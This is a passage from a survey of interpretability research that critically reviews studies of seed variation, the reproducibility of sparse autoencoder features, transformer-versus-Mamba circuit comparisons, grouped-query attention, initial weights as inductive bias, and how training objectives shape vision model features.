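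The interventions don't support the conclusion that these heads carry out the nesting rule. When the researchers forced every head to spread its attention evenly, accuracy on unfamiliar strings fell in models whose heads had attended to the positions where the condition fails. It rose in models whose heads had attended to the other positions, so these heads had been interfering with the rule whose presence they predicted. On familiar strings, the same intervention lowered accuracy by only 0.6% on average. A researcher who compared these models only on familiar inputs would have missed both the different rules and the different roles of the heads.

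Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that runs also split into groups on tasks that models of a given size can only just learn. They trained transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, with 200 seeds for each model size. The smallest models all failed. Once models had three layers, or two heads per layer, some runs succeeded and others failed, forming two separate peaks in the distribution of results. The share of successful runs then rose gradually with size. Someone who trained only one model of each size could instead see performance jump suddenly, at a size that depended on the seed. The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure of error, so they weren't a result of scoring answers as right or wrong.

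They saw the same split in a real language model. Retraining one from scratch many times was too expensive, so they gave the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B new random weights, then continued training on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. When questions made up 10% of the mixture, some of the 80 runs scored near 0% because they failed to answer in the required format. The rest scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model three times as large, scored around 25% or higher in every run. All the runs started from the same weights in their other layers, so models trained from scratch might vary more.

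Near such a threshold, comparing one run per architecture is almost worthless. If half of all runs succeed in both architectures, a single run of each will give different results half the time. An average over many runs can mislead too. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, point out that researchers who study a phenomenon across seeds implicitly treat whatever is specific to one seed as noise. This is reasonable if the runs scatter around a typical value. But if 40 models score 0% and 40 score 100%, the average of 50% describes none of them.

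### Two dictionaries for one model

The results vary just as much when the model stays the same and only the autoencoder's seed changes. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders on one layer of Pythia-160M. Each had 32,768 entries, both received the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only their initial weights differed.

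Both dictionaries describe the same activation space, so Paulo and Belrose could compare directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for directions that coincide and 0 for directions at right angles. Comparing directions between different models would require a map from one space to the other. Each dictionary entry has an encoder direction, which determines when it is active, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose found the best one-to-one pairing of entries twice, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. They counted an entry as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7. That threshold is far above chance, since the best match among 32,768 random directions in a space of 768 dimensions would have a similarity of only about 0.15.

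Only 42% of the entries passed. The figure was 30% for a dictionary of 131,000 entries on Llama 3 8B, a much larger language model. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more autoencoders on Pythia-160M and found that about 35% of a dictionary's entries still had no counterpart in any of the other eight dictionaries.

Many of the unshared entries were hard to describe, but some had good labels. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. This description scored 0.865 out of 1 on an automated test, well above the average of 0.72, yet the entry's assigned partner in the other dictionary was active on short groups of characters inside longer words. A second autoencoder may therefore not find the same feature, even when the feature has a convincing label.

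A shared seed can make features look more alike than they are. Paulo and Belrose learned from the Gemma Scope team that every autoencoder in Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models, had started from the same seed. They think the shared seed probably explains why another group succeeded in matching features between adjacent layers.

### Which features recur

Researchers can't tell from a single percentage which entries to trust. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 entries, of which 64 could be active at a time. For each entry in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries contained a match, meaning an entry with a decoder similarity of at least 0.7. They called an entry stable if it had a match in at least 95% of the other dictionaries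 and unstable if it had one in at most 5%. They found that 52% of the entries were stable and 10% were unstable. Their definition is more lenient than Paulo and Belrose's because it ignores encoder directions.

The unstable entries were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. Unstable entries tended to respond to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation, while stable entries more often responded to phrases, grammatical constructions or broader meanings. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the automatic descriptions of unstable entries but only 11% of those for stable entries. Removing stable entries damaged both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

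Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable features collapsed, but automatic descriptions of the features could still score highly, as in Heap and colleagues' study. Retraining the autoencoder is therefore a better check than scoring the descriptions.

The type of autoencoder makes a large difference. The table compares four types at similar levels of sparsity. TopK is the version described earlier. ReLU penalises the total activation instead of fixing the number of active entries, JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each entry, and HierarchicalTopK learns to reconstruct with several values of K at once.

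| Type | Average number of active entries | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

Reconstruction is worst in the most reproducible dictionary and best in the least reproducible one. JumpReLU looks like a good compromise, since it reconstructs nearly as well as TopK with about a third as many unstable entries. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap fell as dictionaries grew, which may partly explain why earlier studies of smaller ReLU dictionaries on GPT-2 reported that more than 90% of features recurred.

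### Attempts to make dictionaries reproducible

The simplest remedy would be more training data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million, keeping the number of training steps the same. For one autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B, reconstruction was already close to the reference at 25 million tokens. But the share of features that matched the reference, by the same strict rule as in Paulo and Belrose's study, was 2% at 5 million tokens, 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. Two autoencoders can therefore reconstruct about equally well while sharing few features.

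The study varied the amount of data rather than the seed. In two of the paper's three example pairs, the matched entries have the same index number in their respective dictionaries. Entries have no natural order, so this suggests that the runs began from the same initial weights. If so, the study's figures may overstate how well independent runs would agree.

More training data reduces the instability across seeds but doesn't seem to eliminate it. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this by increasing the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens and comparing different seeds. The share of unstable entries fell at first, then levelled off at about 8%. The stable share was still rising at the end, but at a slowing rate.

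They also pooled the entries of several dictionaries, removed near-duplicates, and used those that reappeared most often as the starting point for a new dictionary of the original size. After brief further training, the new dictionary reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one and contained far fewer unstable entries. The drop in unstable entries was partly to be expected, because they had selected the starting entries for stability. The method also requires training several autoencoders to produce one dictionary. The further training made some entries less stable again, which suggests that unstable directions can be useful for reconstruction.

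Three other groups changed the training itself and reported more consistent features. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, Fel and colleagues tie each dictionary direction to typical points in the data, while Wang and colleagues rank the entries and train ever longer portions of the list to reconstruct the activations. Cho and colleagues trained on text that the model itself had generated. However, Karl Li cites a later study that traced the stability of Fel and colleagues' method to how its dictionaries are initialised and to the measure used to score them.

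Predicting which entries will recur from a single dictionary would take less compute than training several. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three autoencoders on the small model Pythia-70m, then tried to tell stable from unstable entries using only one dictionary. The best single predictor was crowding, the average similarity between an entry's direction and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Given one stable and one unstable entry, crowding ranked the stable one higher about 82% of the time, while how often an entry was active did so 61% of the time. Six such statistics together reached 87%. The same formula worked almost as well on larger Pythia models and somewhat less well on GPT-2.

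Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, because they thought every run would have to find an isolated direction, while runs could differ more in a crowded region. However, an entry in a crowded region could easily match a neighbour above the threshold in another dictionary, even if its true counterpart was missing. To test this, they compared when the matched entries were active. The median correlation was 0.90 for the best match and no more than 0.03 for the second-best. So the matches were genuine, at least among entries that recurred in all three runs.

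### Whether matched features do the same thing

Two entries can point in the same direction and still be active on different inputs, so Karl Li tested whether removing an entry has the same effect as removing its match. Li ran the test on two vision transformers, DINOv2 and SigLIP, using three combinations of model, layer and dictionary size. For each combination, Li trained five autoencoders from different seeds and compared 2,560 matched pairs.

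Removing an entry changes the model's output by some vector δ, and removing its match changes it by δ′. The error is

‖δ′ − δ‖² / ‖δ‖²

summed over a set of test images. A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25. If the second change has the same direction as the first but half the size, for example, the error is exactly 0.25 and the pair just passes.

Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the combination. No pair passed if one autoencoder had random decoder directions or if Li shuffled the matches among trained entries. Many matches therefore reflect more than coincidentally similar directions, but the range is too wide to assume that an intervention will carry over. The autoencoders were trained on only 4,000 images, and at one layer the dictionaries had more than 500 active entries per image patch, so better autoencoders might agree more.

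Li also calculated the same error at the layer where the entries are removed. There it equals

1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the similarity of the two decoder directions, ρ measures how similarly the entries are active across image patches, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. This shows how lenient the usual threshold of 0.7 is. Even if two entries are active in exactly the same pattern (ρ = 1) and r has the most favourable value, a similarity of 0.7 gives an error of 0.51. To reach 0.25, the similarity has to be at least 0.87. The error at this layer predicted the result of the full test well, with mistakes on at most 1.3% of pairs in the first set of test images. Many pairs that other studies count as the same feature would therefore probably fail Li's test.

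### Features or subspaces

Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is "a pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space" rather than a list of the features a model really uses. On this reading, an autoencoder divides the space as a mapmaker might divide a continent into regions, and another division could be just as good.

Gerasimov and colleagues offer a different explanation for the unstable entries. If part of a model's activations fill a plane, one autoencoder might learn three directions in it, at 0°, 120° and 240°, while another learns 60°, 180° and 300°. Each set can reconstruct any point in the plane by adding positive amounts of two directions. For example, the direction at 60° is the sum of those at 0° and 120°. But the closest directions in the two sets are 60° apart, which gives a similarity of 0.5, so comparing individual entries would show no match even though the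 plane is stable across both autoencoders.

They tested the idea on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions, where 20 of the features lay in a single plane. Autoencoders with different seeds almost always recovered the other 80 features, but a typical direction learned for the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. In GPT-2, too, the unstable entries filled fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and the subspace from one run fit the unstable entries of another well.

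The evidence from GPT-2 is weaker than the example of the plane suggests. Gerasimov and colleagues estimate that the unstable entries fill about 59 to 65% of the layer's 768 dimensions, or more than 450. A person could hardly name a subspace that large as a concept, and any two subspaces of that size must overlap considerably. Lim and colleagues' result is also hard to reconcile with this account. Unstable entries packed into a smaller region might be expected to have closer neighbours, but the entries with close neighbours were the stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues say they haven't shown that every unstable feature arises this way.

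About half of the dictionary entries for GPT-2 came back in nearly every run. They accounted for most of the reconstruction and largely disappeared when the model had random weights. Something in the trained model must explain this, so the claim that features aren't real units goes too far. But the model may not use exactly those directions, since all 96 autoencoders had the same design and could share its biases. Paulo and Belrose note, for example, that a larger dictionary may replace one feature with several more specific ones.

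When comparing models, it makes sense to rely mainly on the stable entries and to check the others as a group, for example by testing whether a linear map can recover them from the second model. A study also needs to retrain the autoencoder on the same model. If 40% of model A's entries have a partner in model B, and 42% have a partner in a second dictionary for model A by the same measure, then the comparison has found almost no difference between the models, even though 40% sounds low.

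## What does the architecture change?

Two models with different architectures also have different initial weights, and each needs its own dictionary, so any difference between them includes the seed effects described above. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) measured those effects separately in *Towards Universality*, which was, as far as they knew, the first comparison of a transformer's features with those of a state space model.

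The two models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, are unusually well matched. They are similar in size, split text into the same tokens, and were trained on the same dataset, the Pile. Both keep a vector of 768 numbers for each token. A transformer layer has separate blocks for attention and the multilayer perceptron, while Mamba uses a single kind of block for both jobs. Mamba therefore has 24 layers to Pythia's 12.

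### Transformer and Mamba features

Wang and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 24,576 entries on each layer of Pythia and Mamba, then ran both models on a million tokens of web text. For each Pythia feature, they recorded its highest correlation with any Mamba feature. They repeated the search in a Pythia model trained from another seed, and again in a second set of autoencoders for the original Pythia.

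| Where they looked for partners | What differs from the original | Average best correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same Pythia, new dictionaries | dictionary seed | 0.81 |
| Pythia trained from another seed | dictionary and model seed | 0.76 |
| Mamba | dictionary, model seed and architecture | 0.74 |

The Mamba score is 0.26 below a perfect match. Changing only the dictionary lowers the score by 0.19, a new model seed lowers it by another 0.05, and the change of architecture lowers it by only 0.02 more. Comparing neurons instead of dictionary entries showed almost no similarity between Pythia and Mamba.

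The averages cover 294,912 Pythia features, so chance variation among features hardly affects them. But the study used only one Mamba and one alternative Pythia, so it can't show whether 0.74 is outside the normal range for two transformers. The results do suggest that architecture has no large effect on the average, unless the alternative Pythia was an unusually poor match.

The method may also make the gap look smaller than it is. Mamba has twice as many layers as Pythia, so each Pythia feature had twice as many candidates for its best match in Mamba as in the other Pythia model. And many features are too simple to reveal a difference. More than 30% of Pythia's features had a match in Mamba with a correlation above 0.95, but Wang and colleagues found that these features mostly respond to single tokens, such as a punctuation mark or a prefix. Any model that receives the same tokens, perhaps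 even an untrained one, could have a feature for an opening bracket. The researchers also had GPT-4o rate the features for complexity, and the more complex ones tended to have lower correlations, mostly between 0.3 and 0.8.

To allow for this, they took each feature's correlation with its Mamba partner and subtracted its correlation with its partner in the other Pythia. The result was close to zero for more than 60% of features and between −0.22 and 0.14 for 90%. If 60% of the features contribute nothing to the gap, the average gap among the rest is 0.05, and some features' correlations drop by far more than that. Knowing which concepts those features represent would be more useful than knowing the average.

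Matching features also tended to occur at the same relative depth. For example, the best match for a feature in Pythia's layer 3 was usually around Mamba's layer 6. The correspondence was looser when Wang and colleagues searched Pythia for matches to Mamba's features. Mamba's first seven layers mostly matched Pythia's first three, and the researchers think Mamba uses a larger share of its depth for simple features. They repeated the main comparison with RWKV-169M, another alternative to the transformer, and got similar but slightly lower scores.

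### Induction with a delay

Mamba has no attention heads, so it can't contain the transformer's two-head induction circuit, but it can still continue repeated sequences. Suppose a text contains "Mrs Dalloway said" and later "Mrs" again. To find out how Mamba predicts "Dalloway", Wang and colleagues replaced parts of its activations with those from a text in which another word followed the first "Mrs". They then measured how far the score of the right continuation fell. (They used random sequences of tokens, but the principle is the same.)

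Replacing the memory in layer 17 lowered the score by 8 to 10 points. If the other scores stay the same, an 8-point drop divides the odds of the right token by about 3,000. Layer 20 had a weaker effect, and most other layers had very little.

Each Mamba layer has a short convolution, which mixes a token's vector with those of the three tokens before it. In layer 17, this convolution brings "Mrs" and "Dalloway" together at the next token, "said", and the layer writes them into its memory there. The second "Mrs" then retrieves "Dalloway". Wang and colleagues call this one-token delay "off-by-one". They also saw it in sentences where the model must work out who received a gift, like the "John and Mary" sentences that Sun and Toneva used. The architecture doesn't require the delay, and Wang and colleagues don't know why it develops.

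They conclude that both models use the same induction algorithm. That is fair if the algorithm is described as "store each token with the one before it, then look it up", but they compared the circuits by hand and did not measure how similar they were. The circuits differ in ways that matter to anyone applying a finding from one model to the other. A transformer stores the association at "Dalloway", but replacing the input to Mamba's layer 17 memory at that position had no effect.

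### A claim of near-total agreement

*Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues, 2026) makes the much stronger claim that 99.98% of Mamba-130m's features align strongly with a Pythia-70m feature. The paper compares a middle layer of each model on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia, but its measure of alignment doesn't support the claim.

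Nagaraj and colleagues used Jaccard similarity, which is the number of tokens on which both features are active divided by the number on which at least one is. It is 1 if the features are active on exactly the same tokens and 0 if they are never active on the same token. The best scores for the 12,288 Mamba features ranged from 0.234 to 0.412. After seeing this range, they set the threshold for strong alignment at 0.35, and 12,285 features passed. With a threshold of 0.45, none would have passed.

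Even the highest similarity, 0.412, is modest. Two features with that score that are each active on 1,000 tokens share about 580 of them. One of the pairs just below the threshold, with a similarity of 0.324, shows that such a score can be weak evidence of a shared concept. The Pythia feature responds most strongly to line breaks after the time "5:00" in tables. Nagaraj and colleagues say that its Mamba partner also responds to these tables, but the examples they list for it are a slash in a web address, the hyphen in "K-12" and part of a capitalised Spanish word.

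Whether 0.35 is better than chance depends on how often the features are active, which the paper doesn't report. Two unrelated features that are each active on one token in a thousand would have a similarity of about 0.0005, so 0.35 would be impressive. But if a Mamba feature is active on 40% of tokens and some Pythia feature is active on nearly all of them, their similarity is about 0.4, whatever they represent. This explanation is hard to dismiss because almost every feature scored between 0.35 and 0.412, whereas Wang and colleagues found many nearly perfect matches and many poor ones for the same Mamba model. It would help to know how many different Pythia features appear among the best partners, because if a handful of very active ones were the best match for thousands of Mamba features, the scores wouldn't be evidence of shared concepts.

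Nagaraj and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds only describe the observed range, that they have no chance baseline, and that the Pythia dictionary's 32,768 entries give each Mamba feature more chances to be matched. They used only one seed for each model. Their data are therefore compatible with both near-total agreement and very little agreement.

Similarity scores can be misleading even with a better-known measure such as CKA. *Cross-Architecture CKA Reveals Where Sequence Models Converge and Diverge* compared transformers with LSTMs and GRUs, two older recurrent designs that carry a memory from token to token. On a task with nested brackets, CKA was 0.90 between the two recurrent designs and 0.55 to 0.68 between them and the transformer. But the recurrent models were also much better at the tasks, which may partly explain the lower similarity. CKA between architectures stayed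 moderate even when every model performed near chance, so that similarity can't reflect a shared solution to the task.

### Retrieval in seven architectures

Tests of how models solve a task avoid some of these problems. In associative recall, a model reads pairs such as "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1", then sees "C" and must answer "3". Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, trained small models with seven architectures on this task. Each text contained 32 pairs, from a vocabulary of 8,192 symbols. The researchers tuned the learning rate for each architecture and trained all the models on the same 100,032 examples. They could therefore rule out differences in data or tokenizer, which is rarely possible with models that other people trained.

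To find out how a model solves the task, they changed the first C to another letter, which makes the question unanswerable. They then copied activations from the original text back into the model at a single position, just before the second layer, and checked whether the right answer returned. If it returns when they restore the position of the 3, the first layer must have stored the letter with its number for the second layer to look up, which is induction. If it returns only when they restore the final C, the first layer has already retrieved the answer, which they call direct retrieval.

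The table gives the probability of the right answer for the widest models:

| Architecture | Original text | First C changed | Restored at the 3 | Restored at the final C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer | 100.0% | 4.8% | 100.0% | 4.3% |
| Based | 98.5% | 7.4% | 98.5% | 7.1% |
| Mamba | 90.3% | 4.9% | 5.4% | 90.3% |
| DeltaNet | 84.8% | 1.3% | 0.5% | 84.7% |
| Hyena | 29.9% | 1.5% | 1.6% | 29.9% |

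The other two architectures, H3 and BaseConv, hardly learned the task and stayed below 10% accuracy. Based, which alternates short convolutions with a form of attention that needs less compute, behaves like the transformer. Mamba performs almost as well as Based but appears to use a different method, which accuracy alone would not have shown.

Arora and colleagues then looked inside Mamba's layers. Mamba failed to learn the task when they removed the short convolution or limited it to the current token. The convolution combines each letter with its number, and the layer's memory then handles the lookup. In nine of the ten Mamba models that had learned the task, the information about the C arrived at the next letter, F, rather than at the C or the 3. Wang and colleagues found the same one-token delay in a full language model. Because Mamba still forms an association first and looks it up afterwards,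 Arora and colleagues concluded that it does perform induction after all, within one layer instead of two.

They also designed a harder task, associative treecall, in which the two halves of a pair needn't be next to each other. It is like reading "Ann ordered the soup and Ben, who was late, had the fish" and then being asked who had the fish. The texts come from a random grammar that nests symbols inside one another, so the distance between the two halves varies and a four-token convolution often can't span both. Most architectures used the same mechanism as before, and Mamba was best or tied for best at every width.

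Without the convolution, Mamba still reached 93.4% on this task at the largest width, slightly more than Based. Restoring activations at the answer's position in the text now brought back most of its performance, which means it had learned induction across two layers, like a transformer. Mamba can therefore learn the transformer's method but normally doesn't when the convolution offers a shortcut. The distinction between "transformer" and "state space model" is too coarse to explain these results, because the convolution, a small component that Mamba shares with Based, accounts for much of Mamba's behavior.

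These experiments isolate the architecture better than most, but the models are tiny and the tasks are artificial. The results also depend partly on luck or on training settings. DeltaNet scored 85% at one width, 56% at twice that width and 85% at four times that width. Only one Mamba model stored the information at the number, as a transformer would. A study with several seeds for each architecture could measure how often such exceptions occur.

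### Grouped-query attention

Transformers also differ from one another. An attention head computes a query, a key and a value vector for each token. It compares the current token's query with the keys of earlier tokens to compute a weight for each, then adds up their values in those proportions. In standard multi-head attention, every head has its own queries, keys and values. In grouped-query attention, several heads have separate queries but share one set of keys and values, which saves memory when the model is running. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example, each layer has 12 query heads but only two sets of keys and values, so heads 0 to 5 share one set and heads 6 to 11 share the other.

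*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) argues that the sharing in grouped-query attention concentrates circuits in fewer places and makes large models easier to study. Venkatesh compared three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention, with three Pythia models, which use standard attention. He removed attention heads one at a time, starting with the most important, and counted how many removals it took to cut a model's performance by 80%.

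| Task | Pythia-1.4B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Pythia-6.9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identifying who received an object | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 22 | 6 | 28 | 6 |
| Recalling facts known to every model in the family | 50 | 1 | 93 | 1 |

The counts aren't comparable, because a removal in Qwen affects more of the model. Venkatesh notes in an appendix that removing a shared set of keys and values disables every query head that depends on it. In the two Qwen models in the table, that means six or seven heads. On the first task, a single removal in Qwen2.5-1.5B disables six query heads, whereas the two removals needed in Pythia-1.4B disable only two. On repeated sequences, six removals in Qwen2.5-1.5B could disable as many as 36 heads, more than the 22 in Pythia-1.4B. A large difference clearly remains only for factual recall.

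The heads removed in Qwen also may not be circuits for these specific tasks. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the most important head for both identifying recipients and recalling facts is head 6 in the first layer. In Qwen2.5-7B, the most important heads for the two tasks are also in the first layer, and they share their keys and values. These heads may do some basic processing that nearly everything later in the network needs. Venkatesh removed a random head from a middle layer as a control, and this did no damage, but that doesn't rule out that the first-layer heads serve a general purpose. A better test would be to measure how much removing them damages ordinary text prediction.

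The smallest Qwen model has grouped-query attention too, but its most important heads are elsewhere, in layer 23 for identifying recipients and layer 4 for recalling facts. So the attention design doesn't determine where these computations happen. Venkatesh describes the change between the 0.5B and 1.5B models as a phase transition, but with only one model at each of three sizes, the change could also be a difference between training runs.

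Venkatesh acknowledges that Pythia and Qwen2.5 also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe. The prompts for the factual questions differed too, with Pythia completing sentences and Qwen answering questions. Any of these differences could affect how many heads a task involves. Venkatesh considers grouped-query attention the simplest explanation but agrees that isolating its effect would require comparing models with and without it whose training is otherwise matched.

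### Families of released models

Another comparison of transformers suggests that a model's family can matter more than the details of its layout. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* (2026) examined how models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters compare numbers. The Qwen models all had very similar circuits, despite differences in size and architecture, with a few attention heads in particular places writing the relevant signal. In models from other families, the information appeared much earlier and was spread over many components. All of these models are transformers that can do the task, so neither the broad architecture nor the ability determines the circuit. Sun and Toneva's finding of low congruity between GPT-2 and Pythia is consistent with this. Models from one developer are likely to share data and training methods as well as design, and these comparisons don't show which of these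 factors makes models in a family similar.

Programming languages allow a more systematic comparison because their grammar provides a list of concepts in advance. *What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026) used 58 concepts from Python and 57 from Rust, such as loops and imports, to compare two code-writing models from different developers, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. For each concept, Wilam wrote prompts that contained it in many settings and recorded which neurons were active in every prompt. A second set of prompts used the same keyword without its grammatical role, such as the word "for" in a comment. The concept fraction is the share of the recorded neurons that are not also active for the keyword alone. If 1,000 neurons are active for every loop and 900 of them are also active for the word "for", the concept fraction is 0.1.

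By this measure, the concepts ranked in a similar order across the models, with a rank correlation of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. But the concept fraction peaked in different layers, around 17 to 19 of 28 in Qwen and 6 to 7 of 32 in DeepSeek. Wilam concludes that the task determines which concepts get their own circuitry, while the model determines where that circuitry is and how it builds up from layer to layer.

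The first half of that conclusion is less informative than it sounds, because the measure only counts neurons. A concept can have the same rank in two models that represent it differently. Wilam also finds that the ranking depends on how ambiguous a keyword is. "For" and "if" appear in many kinds of English sentences, so it isn't surprising that both models have few neurons reserved for their use in Python. Some of the agreement may come from the prompts, and the study didn't include an untrained model to show how much.

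The difference in layers may come from the threshold Wilam used. In every layer of both models, a neuron counted as active if its activation was above 0.5 or below -0.5. Layers with larger activations overall therefore appear to have larger circuits, and in Qwen's late layers nearly every neuron passed. In a separate test, linear classifiers could tell concepts from mere keywords with at least 97.6% accuracy in all 28 of Qwen's layers. So the information is present from the first layer, and the late peak shows only where this measure is highest. This result isn't evidence against the matching depths that Wang and colleagues found, because the two studies measured different things.

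Wilam tested the effect of removing neurons only on Python in Qwen. Of the seven concepts with reported results, four passed clearly, two passed narrowly, and "break" failed because removing random neurons did more damage than removing the neurons for that concept. Wilam says that "model-determined" covers everything that differs between the two training runs, including the data, the architecture and the initial weights.

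### Architecture and initial weights

Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, tried to separate the effects of a network's architecture from those of its initial weights. An inductive bias is anything other than the data that influences which solution a network learns. Researchers usually start every architecture from random weights and attribute differences in what the networks learn to the architecture. But the initial weights can also have a large effect. In an earlier study they cite, a network with specially chosen initial weights learned new linguistic rules from 100 examples, while the same architecture needed about 20,000 when it started from random weights.

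They chose the initial weights by meta-learning, which means training on many related tasks to find a good starting point for new ones. From the starting weights θ, the network takes one training step on a few examples of a task:

θ′ = θ − α ⊙ ∇L(θ)

Here ∇L(θ) is the gradient, which shows how the error on those examples changes with each weight, α sets the size and direction of the step for each weight, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Meta-learning then adjusts θ and α to reduce the error of θ′ on other examples of the same task, and repeats this over thousands of tasks.

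The researchers trained 430 models in this way, using multilayer perceptrons, convolutional networks, LSTMs and transformers. In one experiment, the networks had to learn a rule such as "red and not striped" from pictures of a few labelled objects. The table compares their accuracy after five examples with that of the same architectures trained for 200 steps from random weights.

| Architecture | Random initial weights | Meta-learned initial weights |
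| --- | --- | --- |
| Multilayer perceptron | 63.5% | 82.3% |
| Convolutional network | 71.7% | 84.2% |
| LSTM | 71.5% | 84.9% |
| Transformer | 71.6% | 85.8% |

The gap between the best and worst architectures shrank from 8.2 percentage points to 3.5, and with 15 examples it went from 2.8 points to 0.9. Part of this may be a ceiling effect, because five examples often fit several rules and no network can do better than guess among them. Even so, a perceptron with suitable initial weights did far better than a transformer with random ones, so in this experiment the initial weights mattered more than the architecture.

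The differences between architectures didn't always disappear. In another experiment, the networks had to learn a modular arithmetic function from noisy examples. After meta-learning on odd moduli, they were tested on even ones, with 20 examples presented as images. The average squared error was 0.87 for the LSTM and 2.48 for the transformer. Bencomo and colleagues also found that architectures that did well starting from random weights also tended to do better after meta-learning, and that every architecture did badly on tasks far from its training tasks.

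Architecture therefore limits what a network learns less strictly than a comparison from random initial weights suggests. Mamba's switch to two-layer induction is similar, although there the researchers changed a component instead of the initial weights. But Bencomo and colleagues measured only performance. Four networks that classify the pictures equally well could still represent the rule differently, just as the bracket models had learned different rules despite nearly perfect scores on familiar strings.

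## What does the training objective change?

The training objective determines which information in the data helps reduce a network's error. A network that classifies photographs can ignore which way a dog is facing, but a network that fills in missing parts of photographs needs that information. The two might therefore learn different concepts even with the same architecture and data. The effect of the objective is hard to test separately because changing the objective often requires changing the data. For example, training a network to match pictures with captions requires pictures that have captions. Most of the evidence comes from image models, which developers train with a wider range of objectives than they use for language models.

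### Counting concept detectors

An early way to compare objectives was to count the concepts that individual neurons detect. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) assembled images with labels for about 1,200 concepts, including colours, textures, materials, objects and scenes. For most concepts the labels mark the exact pixels, so they could check whether a neuron was active where the concept appeared.

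They found the activation level that a neuron exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across all the images. They marked the regions above this level and scored how well these matched the regions labelled as, say, "dog". The score is the Jaccard similarity, which is the area in both regions divided by the area in at least one, each totalled over all the images.

A neuron counts as a dog detector if "dog" is its best-scoring concept and the score is above 0.04. This standard is lenient, because if the neuron's regions and the dog regions have the same total area, they need to overlap by only about 8%. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. Human raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels for interpretable neurons in the last convolutional layer of one network, compared with 91% of labels written by people.

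A layer's score is the number of different concepts for which it has at least one detector. Among networks trained to classify images, ResNet scored highest, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. To compare objectives, Bau and colleagues used only versions of AlexNet. Some had learned from labelled photographs, while others were self-supervised, meaning their objective needed no human labels. One of the self-supervised networks had learned to solve jigsaw puzzles made from images, another to predict the sound that accompanies a video frame, and another to colour black-and-white photographs.

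The self-supervised networks had many texture detectors but few object detectors. Bau and colleagues suggest that neurons come to represent whatever the training task requires. Texture may be enough for colouring a photograph, whereas predicting sound may require recognising people and cars. They also give the example of the colouring network, which had almost no colour detectors. That result may have more to do with the network's input than with its objective, because it only received black-and-white images during training. The networks also had different training data, since a network can't learn to predict sound from still photographs.

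Three copies of AlexNet trained from other random seeds had similar numbers of detectors, so chance probably doesn't explain the differences. But the count also depends on how a network stores its concepts, which is a more serious problem. When Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the activations of one layer, 80% of the unique detectors disappeared, although the layer still contained the same information. Adding batch normalisation, a step that keeps activations on a common scale, also reduced the count substantially, while accuracy rose slightly. The self-supervised networks may therefore have represented many objects in directions that didn't line up with single neurons.

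### One dictionary for three vision models

Thasarathan and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing dictionary entries instead of neurons, and they didn't need a list of concepts in advance. Their universal sparse autoencoder shares one code of 6,144 entries across three models: DINOv2, SigLIP and a vision transformer (ViT) trained to classify the labelled photographs in ImageNet. As in a crosscoder, each model has its own encoder and decoder.

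Every training step begins by choosing one of the three models at random, for example SigLIP. SigLIP's encoder produces a code Z for a batch of images. All three decoders then use that code to reconstruct their own model's activations for the same images, and the error is the total over the three:

error = ‖A₁ − ZD₁‖ + ‖A₂ − ZD₂‖ + ‖A₃ − ZD₃‖

Here Aⱼ contains the activations of model j, and Dⱼ is its decoder. The step then adjusts only SigLIP's encoder and decoder. Because a code from SigLIP must also predict the activations of DINOv2 and the ViT, each entry of the code tends to take on the same meaning in all three models.

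To find out which entries the models shared, Thasarathan and colleagues counted how many image patches activated each entry when the code came from each model. If pᵢ is model i's share of these activations, the entry's firing entropy is

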